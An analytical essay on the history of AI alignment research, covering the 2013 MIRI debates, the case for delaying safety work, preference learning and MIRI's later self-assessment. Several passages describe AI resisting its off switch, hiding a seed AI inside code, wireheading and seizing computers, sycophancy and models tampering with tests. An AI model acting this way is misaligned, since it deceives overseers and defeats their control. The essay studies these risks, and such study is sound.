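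Steinhardt called this AI extraordinarily dysfunctional. Amodei said it would need a detailed model of people to make them smile at all, so it was strange to suppose that its goal was so brittle. Yudkowsky replied that the AI fully understood the difference between happiness and a smile, but the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had watched its behaviour without knowing its goal. He argued that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a bad goal. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. Three years later, Amodei and his colleagues watched their boat-racing program pursue points at the expense of the race, which didn't require any mistaken belief about the game.

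Karnofsky eventually objected that everyone was talking as if somebody would write down a goal, give it to a powerful machine and press a button. He expected many opportunities for testing and discovery before that. He agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but he thought "the correct laboratory is the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI" and found it odd to tackle those problems with pure theory when better tools were coming.

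Karnofsky held this view even though he thought he might rate the problem as harder than Yudkowsky did. He said the chance of success was practically zero without the tool, and that the work might become orders of magnitude easier with it and still be almost impossible. He therefore thought the work was too much for a small team trained by Yudkowsky, and wanted a field of brilliant academics like the one that studies string theory.

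MIRI also published a summary of the disagreements, which all five participants approved and which gives Yudkowsky's clearest answer to Karnofsky. Yudkowsky argued that development might be faster and harder to control than people would like, and that by the time the tools were much better, there might be no time left to use them. He also said it wasn't clear that anyone could build an AI that was both extremely helpful with these problems and safe.

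The participants debated at length whether such an AI could be safe. Amodei and Steinhardt found it plausible that people would build a question-answering system with no goals about the world. Yudkowsky thought it possible, but expected it to take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. He thought the practical way to build a powerful AI was to have AIs help design it, and a system without goals would have no design goals either. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that compilers and proof assistants already help programmers without having goals.

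Yudkowsky then imagined asking an AI for code that would help to cure malaria. The code works, but it also contains the seed of another AI. The first AI doesn't hide the seed, but its explanation is too hard to follow and calls the seed a "malaria curing efficiency modulator", so the scientists give up reading and run the code. Amodei answered that people would also have tools for displaying the AI's forecasts, which would eventually differ with and without the extra component.

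Amodei then called the difficulty of making an AI's reasoning transparent the linchpin of the debate. Yudkowsky had just said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. Karnofsky added that how much developers cared about transparency would also matter. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about that, because he thought AI researchers had always looked first for methods that worked and would use them even if they never managed to interpret them. Steinhardt thought getting a system to work and understanding it were more closely linked than that, because programmers have to understand a system to some extent to debug it.

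Near the end, Yudkowsky posed the concrete problem of describing an agent that pursues a goal but doesn't stop people from pressing its off switch. Steinhardt could see how to make a program halt on a signal, but he agreed that an agent that saw a hand moving towards the switch would block it, and that the problem mattered. However, he thought several other problems had to be solved first, so it was not the right one to work on yet. This is a modest kind of prematurity argument, because it is about the order in which to do early work.

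### How the premises hold up

Guarantees of safety do depend on design, and Wang's comparison of AIXI with NARS supports this. But Wang and Goertzel did not consistently treat the design as essential, since both drew conclusions about the safety of machines whose final design they did not know. Wang inferred that any AGI would be adaptive and that no one could guarantee its good behaviour. Goertzel inferred that an AGI on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. If people can know that much in advance, they may also be able to identify dangers, even if the remedies have to wait.

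Nobody in the 2013 conversation claimed to know the design of AGI, and one exchange illustrates their ignorance. Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks were still around but had lost, though the large language models of the following decade would be neural networks. Steinhardt corrected him at the time, calling neural networks "the hottest thing around".

The exchange also shows that some people knew more than others about how advanced AI might be built. Steinhardt knew which methods were doing well, and Muehlhauser's guess about a kluge of machine learning was reasonable. A researcher who took either seriously in 2013 could have worked on the safety of learning systems, with a fair chance that the work would be relevant. The second premise is therefore a stronger objection to MIRI's own programme than to early research in general. Yudkowsky conceded that one of MIRI's main research problems,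 the "Löbian obstacle", might never arise in a real AGI. It concerns a system that reasons by formal logic and needs to trust a successor that reasons in the same way. He valued the problem mainly because it was precise enough for other people to start working on.

Yudkowsky also unintentionally gave evidence that theory goes wrong without experiments. He complained that people who proposed ways to make AI friendly did not try to break their own proposals, as experts in computer security do. He said that when he started, he threw out about ten ideas before reaching a theory that he published, and that one was also "crap". He could see that his ideas were wrong by criticizing them, but he still had not found a right one.

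However, this is a reason to experiment, and researchers could begin without an AGI. Steinhardt mentioned programs that watched a person drive and inferred which kinds of road the person preferred. Yudkowsky thought these programs were far too simple, because the programmers had supplied the road types in advance, but researchers could still experiment on them. If Goertzel could learn about ethics from a video-game character, other people could learn something about misplaced goals from a game-playing program. It was uncertain how much of that would carry over to more powerful systems, but the premise doesn't by itself support waiting.

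Yudkowsky's replies most weaken the fourth premise, that better tools will come before the danger. He said only that progress might be too fast and that helpful AI might not be safe, which does not show the premise to be false. But because so much is at stake, the case for waiting requires a high probability that the tools will both arrive in time and be trustworthy. Karnofsky argued that they were likely to arrive, but he said much less about how people would know that they could trust them.

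Tools that make safety research easier by orders of magnitude would presumably speed up the rest of AI research too. Karnofsky's argument needed tools that helped safety research considerably more than the rest, and nobody present explained why they would. According to the summary, Steinhardt thought that AIs below human level would not greatly affect the development of later ones. If he was right, it is hard to see why they would transform safety research.

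Karnofsky's doubts about predicting the future are also hard to reconcile with this premise. In January 2014 he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again and agreed with Muehlhauser that their main disagreement was about how much anyone can figure out about the future. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, he says that the track record of "visualizing where it's all going is really bad". That is a sound reason to distrust MIRI's picture of a machine rewriting itself, but it applies equally to the expectation that good tools will precede dangerous agents.

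Despite all this, the same effort may still achieve more later, because a researcher with a real system to study will usually learn more in a month than one without. But that is advice about effort, and time can't be saved for later as a donor's money can. Karnofsky was already open to funding work on existential risks in 2014, and by 2016 he had changed his mind about AI.

### Leaving the research to AI

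The plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research developed from Karnofsky's argument. OpenAI adopted a version in July 2023, when it announced a team that would try to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The team broke up within a year, but interest in the idea continued.

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, gave the plan qualified support in his essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He thought there was a real chance of either success or failure. He distinguished empirical research, such as running experiments on models, from conceptual research, such as judging arguments about future systems. Empirical research is easier to check, so he hoped to automate it first and use the results to make AI trustworthy enough for conceptual research. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, attacked the plan in their book *If Anyone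 Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that an AI capable of solving alignment would already be too dangerous to rely on, and that people who don't understand alignment themselves can't easily judge the AI's answers.

The plan is based on the same belief as Karnofsky's, that the problem may be too hard for unaided people and that they should first obtain a better tool. Yudkowsky's 2013 objection applies to it even more strongly. Karnofsky imagined a tool like a map, which a person could read and ignore. The models that now do research write and run code and carry out long tasks as agents, so the line between advising and acting has largely disappeared. They also help build more capable models, which makes the relative speed of safety and capabilities research a practical concern for the companies that use them.

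But supporters of the plan to hand alignment research over to AI can now test it. In 2013 nobody could find out whether an AI would be good at the research or would sabotage it. Researchers can now give a model a problem whose answer they already know, or plant a fault in another model and see whether the first model finds and reports it. Such tests are more convincing for experiments with checkable results than for the philosophical problems that Karnofsky most wanted to postpone. The tests are also alignment research, and people have to do them before they can hand over the rest.

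## Which safety problems could be studied before the design was known, and did the work carry over?

The case for waiting assumed that safety depended on the details of a design nobody yet knew. Researchers who wanted to start early replied that some problems would arise under almost any design, so people could work on those in the meantime.

Scott Alexander made this reply to a general audience in a May 2015 essay, which split the case for early work into five claims. The first three were that humanity will build human-level AI unless it destroys itself first, that later AI will go far beyond that level, and that humanity's existence will then depend on whether the AI's goals match human goals. The other two were that useful research is already possible and that people should probably start on it rather than wait until the need is obvious. Alexander was more than 95 percent confident in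 each of the first three claims, but only about 50 percent confident in the two about research.

Alexander's readers mostly accepted the forecasts but doubted that there was any point in worrying yet. Alexander admitted that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them.

Most of computer security could not be studied before there were computers to secure, but a little of it could, and that counts against the sceptics. In September 1945 the mathematician Claude Shannon finished a secret report for Bell Labs on the theory of ciphers. He proved that if a key is random, as long as the message and never reused, nobody can break the cipher, whatever machine they use. The proof still holds, though it doesn't help against viruses or stolen passwords, which nobody could have studied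 then.

### Wireheading

Alexander thought the early task was more philosophical than technical. He wanted people to find out what kinds of problems they would face. Nobody was proposing to write a program in 2015 that engineers could load into an AI in 2075 as its conscience. He gave three examples of the problems he had in mind.

He began with wireheading, which is named after the electrodes that doctors have implanted in patients' brains for treatment or research. When an electrode is in certain regions, a patient who controls the current may press the button thousands of times an hour and fight anyone who tries to take it away. The brain normally registers reward when a person eats or does something else worth repeating, but the electrode produces the reward without any such activity.

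A machine that learns from reward could go wrong in the same way. Suppose engineers want an AI to cure cancer. A program can respond only to numbers it has access to, so they add a component that counts cures and reward the AI for a higher count. While the AI is weak, it can raise the count only by curing patients, so it appears to be doing what its makers want. Once it can understand and reach its own hardware, it can write the largest number the memory can hold into the counter, which is quicker and brings more reward than any amount of medicine would. A bigger memory would hold a bigger number, so the AI now has a reason to seize other computers and then to turn other things into computers, including people's homes.

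Alexander's other examples concerned how machines make decisions and follow orders. A machine that multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability might obey anyone who threatened it with a large enough punishment, however implausible the threat. A machine told to end world hunger might kill the hungry. Alexander said he would be extraordinarily surprised if future AIs used neither reinforcement learning nor formal decision-making. He was right about reinforcement learning, which developers of today's language models use in the later stages of training.

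But a system that learns from reward won't necessarily pursue the reward itself. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, so it might produce a machine that aims to cure patients rather than to raise the counter. Similarly, most people who know what heroin does still don't take it. Alexander's list of things to study included how a person can understand wireheading and feel no urge to do it. The answer probably depends on how the particular learner works. If so, finding a remedy may require knowing the design, as the sceptics argued.

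Alexander's examples therefore show that people can know something about the dangers of an AI they have not designed, but they are much weaker evidence that people can remove those dangers. He compared the early work to discovering relativity long before anyone builds a fast spaceship, so that the engineers don't have to spend their last few years arguing about basic physics. That would shorten *R*, the research time, but perhaps not by much if building the engine is most of the work.

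### A computer the size of Jupiter

MIRI had a more systematic way of finding early problems, which Nate Soares explained in July 2015. He said researchers should ask what they still couldn't do if the task were far easier, for instance if they had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. From the answers, he kept the problems that mathematicians could make progress on immediately, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

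As an example, Soares asked how anyone would program a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to robotic factories, so that its only goal was to make as much diamond as possible. "Diamond" here means carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

A game would be easier. Imagine a sealed box that shows pictures, takes answers and gives a score. Programmers know in principle how to write a program that gets a very high score from such a box. It treats every possible program up to some length as a guess about how the box works, discards the guesses that conflict with what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and chooses the actions that they predict will score best. It never has to look inside a guess, because it needs only the predicted score. (The box must also be indestructible. Otherwise the best plan is likely to be breaking it open and changing the score, which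 is wireheading again.)

The program receives no score for making diamond, so it has to look inside its own model of the world and find the carbon. In the method just described, the models are opaque. They may also change. A program that begins with atoms and later discovers protons, neutrons and electrons must recognise the same diamonds in the new description. Nobody in 2015 could write such a program for any computer, however fast. Soares inferred that some basic idea was missing, and he claimed that finding such ideas would help make AI safer whatever its architecture.

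In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein listed world-models alongside several other problems. These included how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and how an agent can reason about a successor more intelligent than itself.

Soares supported the method with historical examples. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play it perfectly, given enough time. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion, came 46 years later. Turing and Alonzo Church had also worked out a theory of computation before there were computers. Soares concluded that people predict technology badly but are reasonably good at laying its theoretical foundations decades ahead.

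These are good precedents, but Soares chose them from among the successes, and few people remember foundational work for machines that were never built. Shannon also knew from the rules of chess exactly what counted as winning, whereas much of MIRI's difficulty was in defining a solution.

Yudkowsky had another reason for assuming unlimited computing power, which MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* quoted in 2017. A vague claim that some learning algorithm might do the job can't be proved wrong. Assuming unlimited computing power makes an idea simple enough to put on a whiteboard, where other people can point out the mistake. This is a sound way to get rid of bad ideas, but it can't show whether the idealised machine resembles the one that engineers will build.

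Several readers of Soares's article had that worry. One compared modern AI to computer graphics, where engineers use many approximations and judge them by trying them out. Another suspected that the puzzle about changing world-models came from assuming infinite computing power. In this reader's view, a machine with limited resources would keep several rough models and switch between them, so it would never have a single true model in which to lose track of the carbon.

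Soares answered that programmers in the 1970s had also relied on piles of special rules, until Judea Pearl and others found a general way to reason with probabilities. He expected a programmer from the future to be able to explain how an AI came to model the world, and asked whether his critic instead expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Developers of the most capable systems now have to give roughly that answer, although researchers can identify some of what such a network has learned by examining it after training.

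If MIRI's claim were right, it would refute the prematurity argument, because people could do much of the work without knowing the architecture. But engineers may never have to solve a problem, even one they wouldn't know how to solve with unlimited computing power. For example, language models can discuss carbon in terms of atoms or quantum mechanics, although nobody first worked out how to program a multi-level model of the world. Nobody can yet guarantee that such a system would pursue diamond rather than something that merely resembles it, and that guarantee is the part of the puzzle that mattered for safety.

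### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) focused instead on problems that already existed in machine learning and that people could experiment on immediately. Two of the six co-authors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013. A third, Paul Christiano, was partly funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute's competition. The paper described MIRI's research as more philosophical than its own and noted that MIRI had not focused much on modern machine learning.

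"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain five problems. The robot might break things while it works, or cover up messes instead of removing them. Its owners can't check everything it does, so it must learn from occasional checks. It has to try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

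Preventing a robot from breaking things is harder than it looks. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its way. Its designers can subtract points for knocking over the vase, but nobody can list everything else in the room that it might damage, such as the walls and sockets. They would prefer a general penalty for changing things, but then they have to define what counts as a change.

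A robot penalized for any difference between the room now and the room at the start would try to stop everyone else from changing the room too. The designers might instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot then isn't responsible for what other people do, but "nothing" is hard to define, since suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box can cause harm. The comparison also depends on how the programmers describe the room, because a spinning fan is always changing in one description and always the same in another.

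Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for having the power to affect things, even if it never used that power. One measure of this power, taken from information theory, is empowerment, which is roughly how much control an agent's possible actions give it over what happens next. But a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes scores only one bit on this measure, because the robot can only press it or not. The penalty might even lead the robot to smash the vase immediately so that it could not smash it later.

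"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a first experiment in which an agent moves a block through a simulated room full of vases. Nobody would tell the agent to avoid the vases, and their positions would change each time so that it could not memorise a route. Each proposal in the paper's discussion is clear enough to fail for a definite reason, as Yudkowsky wanted from work at a whiteboard, and the discussion also leads to something people can build and run.

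The two groups used different methods, but their concerns overlapped. Amodei and colleagues also listed wireheading, as an especially difficult form of reward hacking, their term for earning reward in ways the designer did not intend. They pointed out that even the score in a board game is stored in a physical device, where a capable enough agent could tamper with it. Both groups also cited a 2002 experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady oscillation. The search instead produced a radio that picked up the signal from a nearby computer. Soares concluded that tests are not enough, because a simulated circuit board would have left out the radio waves. Amodei and colleagues saw the result as one of many signs that reward hacking was a general problem, and they wanted experiments that would provoke it.

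*Concrete Problems* concedes more to the sceptics than MIRI did. It concentrates on reinforcement learning and learning from labelled examples, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that AI might take other forms. They were betting that part of the design was already known. This disputes the prematurity argument's premise that nobody knows the design, but it leaves open whether anyone could have done the same in 1990.

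*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the 2016 categories to introduce AI safety, along with a later survey that had added monitoring and the wider effects of AI on society. The problems were still unsolved, and they were evidently not specific to the game-playing programs of 2016, since AI systems had changed almost completely in those eight years.

Amodei went further in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a July 2017 interview with the blogger Jeff Kaufman. He said that the most valuable safety research also solves problems people have today. He argued that an intelligent system has to predict, act and have goals, but that researchers had worked mostly on prediction and action, choosing tasks such as Go where the goal is easy to specify. He feared that AGI would arrive while specifying complicated goals was still new to everyone. Working on goals in current systems would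 give people practice, and experiments would show them when they were wrong.

Kaufman asked why charity was needed, since companies also want their systems to follow instructions. Amodei answered that such work has short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so companies will do too little of it. This is plausible, but it limits his claim, because the more useful safety research is today, the more likely somebody would have done it anyway.

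His position makes the prematurity argument less important but doesn't refute it. If early work is useful enough in the near term to justify the effort, little is wasted if it turns out to be irrelevant to AGI. But its usefulness in 2017 was only weak evidence about whether it would be relevant.

### Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips

Amodei's example of good safety work was a paper he had just written with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed the case in which people know good behaviour when they see it but can't write down a reward for it. An agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and a person would take far too long to score it all. The researchers instead had people judge a small sample and trained a second program to predict their judgements.

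The method has three parts that run at the same time. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. A neural network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score each moment, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with these scores as its reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

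To fit the reward model, the researchers needed a rule connecting its numbers to people's choices. If the model gives two clips totals of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

*P* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

Equal totals give each option a 50 percent chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher option 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 95 percent to 91. The computer adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

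They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real score from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as agents that could see the score. The games were harder, but with 5,500 comparisons the agents learned a good deal in most of them. In Enduro, a driving game, they beat the standard method because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so the longest experiments needed about five hours of human time. At the American minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

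The researchers also taught agents tasks that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

When the researchers collected all the judgements at the start and then left the agent to practise, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they kept the same rally going indefinitely. To prevent this, people had to keep judging as the agent's behaviour changed.

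### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019. For InstructGPT, which it described in early 2022, contractors ranked several answers to the same request. Researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, in much the same way.

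OpenAI replaced most of the 2017 system when it applied the method to language models. It used a network that writes text in place of the one that played Atari, had people compare written answers instead of clips, and adopted a newer learning algorithm. It kept the comparisons, the separate reward model and the formula. These require only that the system can learn from a reward and that people can compare its results, and a wide range of designs would meet those conditions.

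By 2026 developers have changed the procedure. Many have AI models make some of the comparisons, following written principles, and some train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers also train models extensively for reasoning, a practice that *AI in 2025*, by the research group FAR.AI, dates to OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Much of this training rewards answers a computer can check, such as the solution to an equation or code that passes its tests, so nobody has to state a preference.

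The failures studied earlier also appeared in newer systems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Much as in Pong, people had rewarded what pleased them, which was not quite what they wanted. Models trained to pass tests have also sometimes tampered with the tests, which is a mild form of wireheading.

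The work did carry over, to a kind of system that its inventors were not studying. It is harder to judge how much it helped alignment. It made language models follow instructions far better, but it depends on people recognising good behaviour, which they do less reliably as the models' work becomes too long or difficult to check. It also helped turn language models into popular products, which brought in the money to build stronger ones. In 2011 Amodei had warned that an attempt to defuse the bomb might set it off, and people who think AI has advanced dangerously fast could make the same criticism of his paper.

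### MIRI's verdict on its own research

MIRI's research had no comparable success, and its leaders have said so about two separate programmes. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on Agent Foundations, the theoretical work that includes the diamond problem. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new, mostly secret programme that involved more engineering.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They had tried to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of improving a neural network through many small adjustments. They stopped partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares did not know whether to blame the failure on MIRI's execution, the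 difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

Sceptics could fairly say they predicted some of this. MIRI had worked on foundations other than gradient descent, and every leading laboratory went on to build its systems with gradient descent. MIRI was trying to offer a better design rather than guess which one would be chosen, but research on an unused design can be just as wasted. But running out of time is an odd reason to think the work began too soon. If the work was possible but slow, MIRI needed to start earlier or hire more people, and in 2015 its research team had only three.

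MIRI continued its theoretical work in 2020. In the same report it singled out two new pieces, including infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered. MIRI's judgement was harsher by 2024, when its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the whole field had made little progress relative to what was required, "including at MIRI". He expected MIRI to put policy and public communication ahead of research and to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* also attributed this shift to growing pessimism about anyone solving alignment in time.

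One MIRI staff member added a dissent to Bourgon's announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with Agent Foundations could help produce safety standards for regulators. Some former members tried to continue the theoretical work elsewhere. According to a comment on *MIRI’s June 2024 Newsletter*, they set up a network and applied for funding, but got relatively little.

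The most favourable recent assessment comes from a MIRI employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. The employee called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI, but that a later, more ambitious push had produced essentially nothing, despite being the right bet. The employee was replying to a would-be donor who had asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded. The reply included no test that an outsider could apply, and the ideas' influence on discussion does not show whether they reduced the work that remains.

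In the same discussion, a critic quoted Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which observed that MIRI's conclusions haven't changed even though today's AI is completely different from what Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. Collier thought the differences might matter, because current models learn from human writing and so take in human values. The employee replied that the architecture had never been crucial. On this view, any system that can do what people most want from AI will be very hard to make safe, and neural networks make it harder because developers train them without understanding how they work. The employee compared this to playing chess against a strong program, where people can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves.

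That is the purest form of the claim that safety problems don't depend on architecture, and it may well be right about the danger. The employee could point to deception and reward hacking in current models, which MIRI had long expected. But in 2015 Soares had promised theoretical tools that would help the programmers of any AI make it reliable, which would have been more useful than foreseeing the danger. A decade later, MIRI's defenders mostly credit it with foreseeing the danger, and few say that the builders of current systems use the tools.

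Another defence is that the failure did little harm. One commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on the field, complained that MIRI had intended to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Someone replied that the plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to solve the theory, and when that proved too hard, nobody had built anything dangerous.

### Why two cases don't settle it

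These two cases can't establish that early experiments carry over while early theory doesn't, because they are famous for how they ended. A fair test would take all the projects that donors funded in, say, 2015, including those of the 37 teams that the Future of Life Institute funded, and find out how many produced something that engineers later used. The two cases also differ in too many ways for anyone to say which difference mattered. Preference learning was public, it used the same methods as most of the field, and two of the best-equipped laboratories in the world worked on it. The programme that MIRI began in 2017 was mostly secret, tried to do without those methods, and belonged to a small charity.

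It is also unclear how much time the successful case saved. Christiano and colleagues said that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to make it work for much more complex behaviour. Companies selling language models would have had strong reasons to develop the method themselves. If they would have managed it by 2023, for example, then a six-year head start sped up progress by about one year. That might still be valuable, but it is a much smaller gain than the method's importance today suggests.

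It is also too early to say how much of the work carried over. The dispute over starting early was about AI that could be catastrophic. Preference learning has been shown to work on systems that people can still mostly supervise, but it could fail on stronger ones. Some theory that looks useless now could turn out to be necessary for those stronger systems, as cryptographers found uses for parts of number theory long after mathematicians had worked them out.

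Preference learning may not count as work done before the architecture of advanced AI was known. If "architecture" means a large neural network that learns from data and rewards, it was already in use in 2017, and the experiment is a success for people who waited. If it means the transformer, the kind of network inside today's language models, the researchers could not have planned for it, because a team at Google published the design in the same month as the backflip experiment.

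## Would there be enough warning to start later?

Even if researchers could study some safety problems before anyone knew the design of AGI, they didn't need to hurry if there would be enough time once the design was known. The economist Robin Hanson thought there would be. He had spent years as an AI researcher and had argued about the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky since 2008, when they shared a blog. He explained his position to Asya Bergal and Robert Long in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, and restated it in June 2022 in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*

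### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson first argued that a donor who invests money today will have more to spend on the problem later. At 5 percent a year, for instance, $1 million becomes about $2.7 million in twenty years. Whoever spends it then will also know more. In 2019, he said, nobody knew how advanced AI would be structured, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy it.

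Hanson also expected trouble to appear on a small scale first. Engineers could wait for car crashes before working out how to deal with them, because each crash was local and killed few people. He accepted that engineers sometimes study failures that have never happened. Before building a nuclear plant, they ask what would follow if a pipe burst or a strut broke. But they work from a particular plan, and he thought people almost never did this kind of analysis from an abstract description.

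So Hanson's default was to wait, and he asked anyone who wanted to start early to show why AI was an exception. He accepted that an early start would be justified if Yudkowsky were right about a hard takeoff, or "foom", so sudden that nobody could influence the AI afterwards. People would have to act before the takeoff, and since they couldn't tell when it would come, they would have to act at once. Hanson thought this scenario was possible, but much less likely than Yudkowsky did. He noticed that many people who worried about AI had distanced themselves from the scenario without offering another reason for haste.

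Hanson thought it made sense to create a field only shortly before anyone needed it. He was scathing about building one earlier, which he compared to asking people in the year 1000 to build a field to study nuclear war or invasions of privacy by the police. His argument is persuasive if AGI is centuries away, and he thought it was at least a century away. If AGI is thirty years away, his rule supports the people who wanted to start right away, because a field can easily take that long to grow. Bergal (2019) thought Hanson's long forecast explained much of his disagreement with people who worried about AI.

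In 2022 Hanson also discussed what losing control of an AI would be like. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but people already know about managers who stop obeying owners and generals who stop obeying governments. Hanson thought the usual remedies would be enough, including competition from other AIs and liability insurance for harm to bystanders. Insurance is a weak safeguard here because an insurer can't pay for a loss greater than its assets, and the dispute was about losses that might include human extinction.

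### How many people should work on it

Hanson said the right number of people working on the problem was never zero, since somebody has to know enough about it to notice when it is time to do more. He thought "a dozen could be fine". Later in the interview he said that 100 people would probably be enough to think in general terms about what might go wrong, and that even 10 might be. At the end of 2016 MIRI and Google DeepMind together had only ten or eleven people on safety research, so his upper figure left plenty of room for growth. One reader who thought AGI might come fairly soon agreed that a hundred seemed reasonable.

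Hanson was more bothered by the number of people who talked about AI risk without researching it. He estimated that tens or hundreds of thousands of people thought about the future in their spare time, and he wanted more of them to explore something else. He suggested a book on twenty future scenarios with one chapter on AI. He also feared that constant warnings would exhaust the public's patience. He said enthusiasts had been announcing for fifty years that the time for space colonies had come, so people might be slow to believe it when it was true.

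Steven Byrnes, who wrote about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, answered Hanson in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019). He couldn't think what the other nineteen chapters would be about, because he expected AGI to dominate any future in which technology kept advancing. He said that nearly everything he read on AI safety was careful not to predict a date, but admitted it was an open secret that many people working on it full-time thought AGI quite likely to arrive within perhaps 10 or 20 years. They were honest to be cautious in public, since nobody knew the date, but they also left unstated a belief that Hanson had good reason to ask them to defend.

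### One jump or a hundred steps

Hanson's conclusion depended on what he called "lumpiness", the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AGI needs a single breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year, with an average wait of 200 years. The chance of getting it would then be 0.5 percent next year and 9.5 percent within twenty years. Hanson agreed that with odds like these people had better do something.

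Now suppose that AGI needs a hundred small advances, one after another, each taking two years on average. The expected wait is still 200 years, but the quick steps and the slow ones largely cancel out. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the wait is likely to differ from its average, falls from 200 years to 20, and the chance of finishing within twenty years is practically zero. Even with just four larger breakthroughs averaging fifty years each, that chance is below one in a thousand.

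Hanson gave several kinds of evidence that progress is mostly smooth. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. Records of the best locomotive of each period show many modest improvements, and the biggest jumps account for little of the total improvement. He also recalled an analysis of an apparent jump, the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over a world champion at Go. In that analysis, the program was ahead of the trend by date but on the trend after adjusting for computing power.

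Byrnes doubted that citations could settle the matter. Mathematicians had tried for about a century to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes, when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on Richard Hamilton's work from the 1980s, so in hindsight the progress looks gradual. But at the time nobody knew whether Hamilton was on the right track or how many steps remained. Citations in mathematics follow the same pattern as in other fields, yet they didn't show that a proof was near.

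Hanson's 2022 essay partly answers this. He wrote that progress in a narrow area, such as a single theorem, often comes in jumps, but that these average out across a wide area. AGI concerns mental tasks in general, which is about as wide as an area can be. However, jumps average out only if they are largely independent. Large language models improved at translation, programming and answering questions together, because developers used the same training method for all these tasks.

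Smooth progress can also be fast. If ninety of the hundred steps are already complete, the expected wait is 20 years rather than 200, and someone who doesn't know the total can't tell which wait to expect. Hanson relied here on experienced AI researchers, who he said were nearly unanimous that AGI was not close. The AlphaGo analysis also poses a problem for his argument. If a program's skill rises steadily with computing power, companies can speed up progress without any jump by buying more computers, as they did on an enormous scale over the following years.

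The danger doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, either. Byrnes described a scenario in which AGI develops over a decade or two and the accidents get worse every year. After each accident, people try remedies that don't work or that make the system less useful, so some of them keep using the dangerous version. He argued that seeing a problem doesn't mean knowing how to fix it. Gradual progress still ends badly if AGI takes *N* years to develop and making it safe takes *N* + 5.

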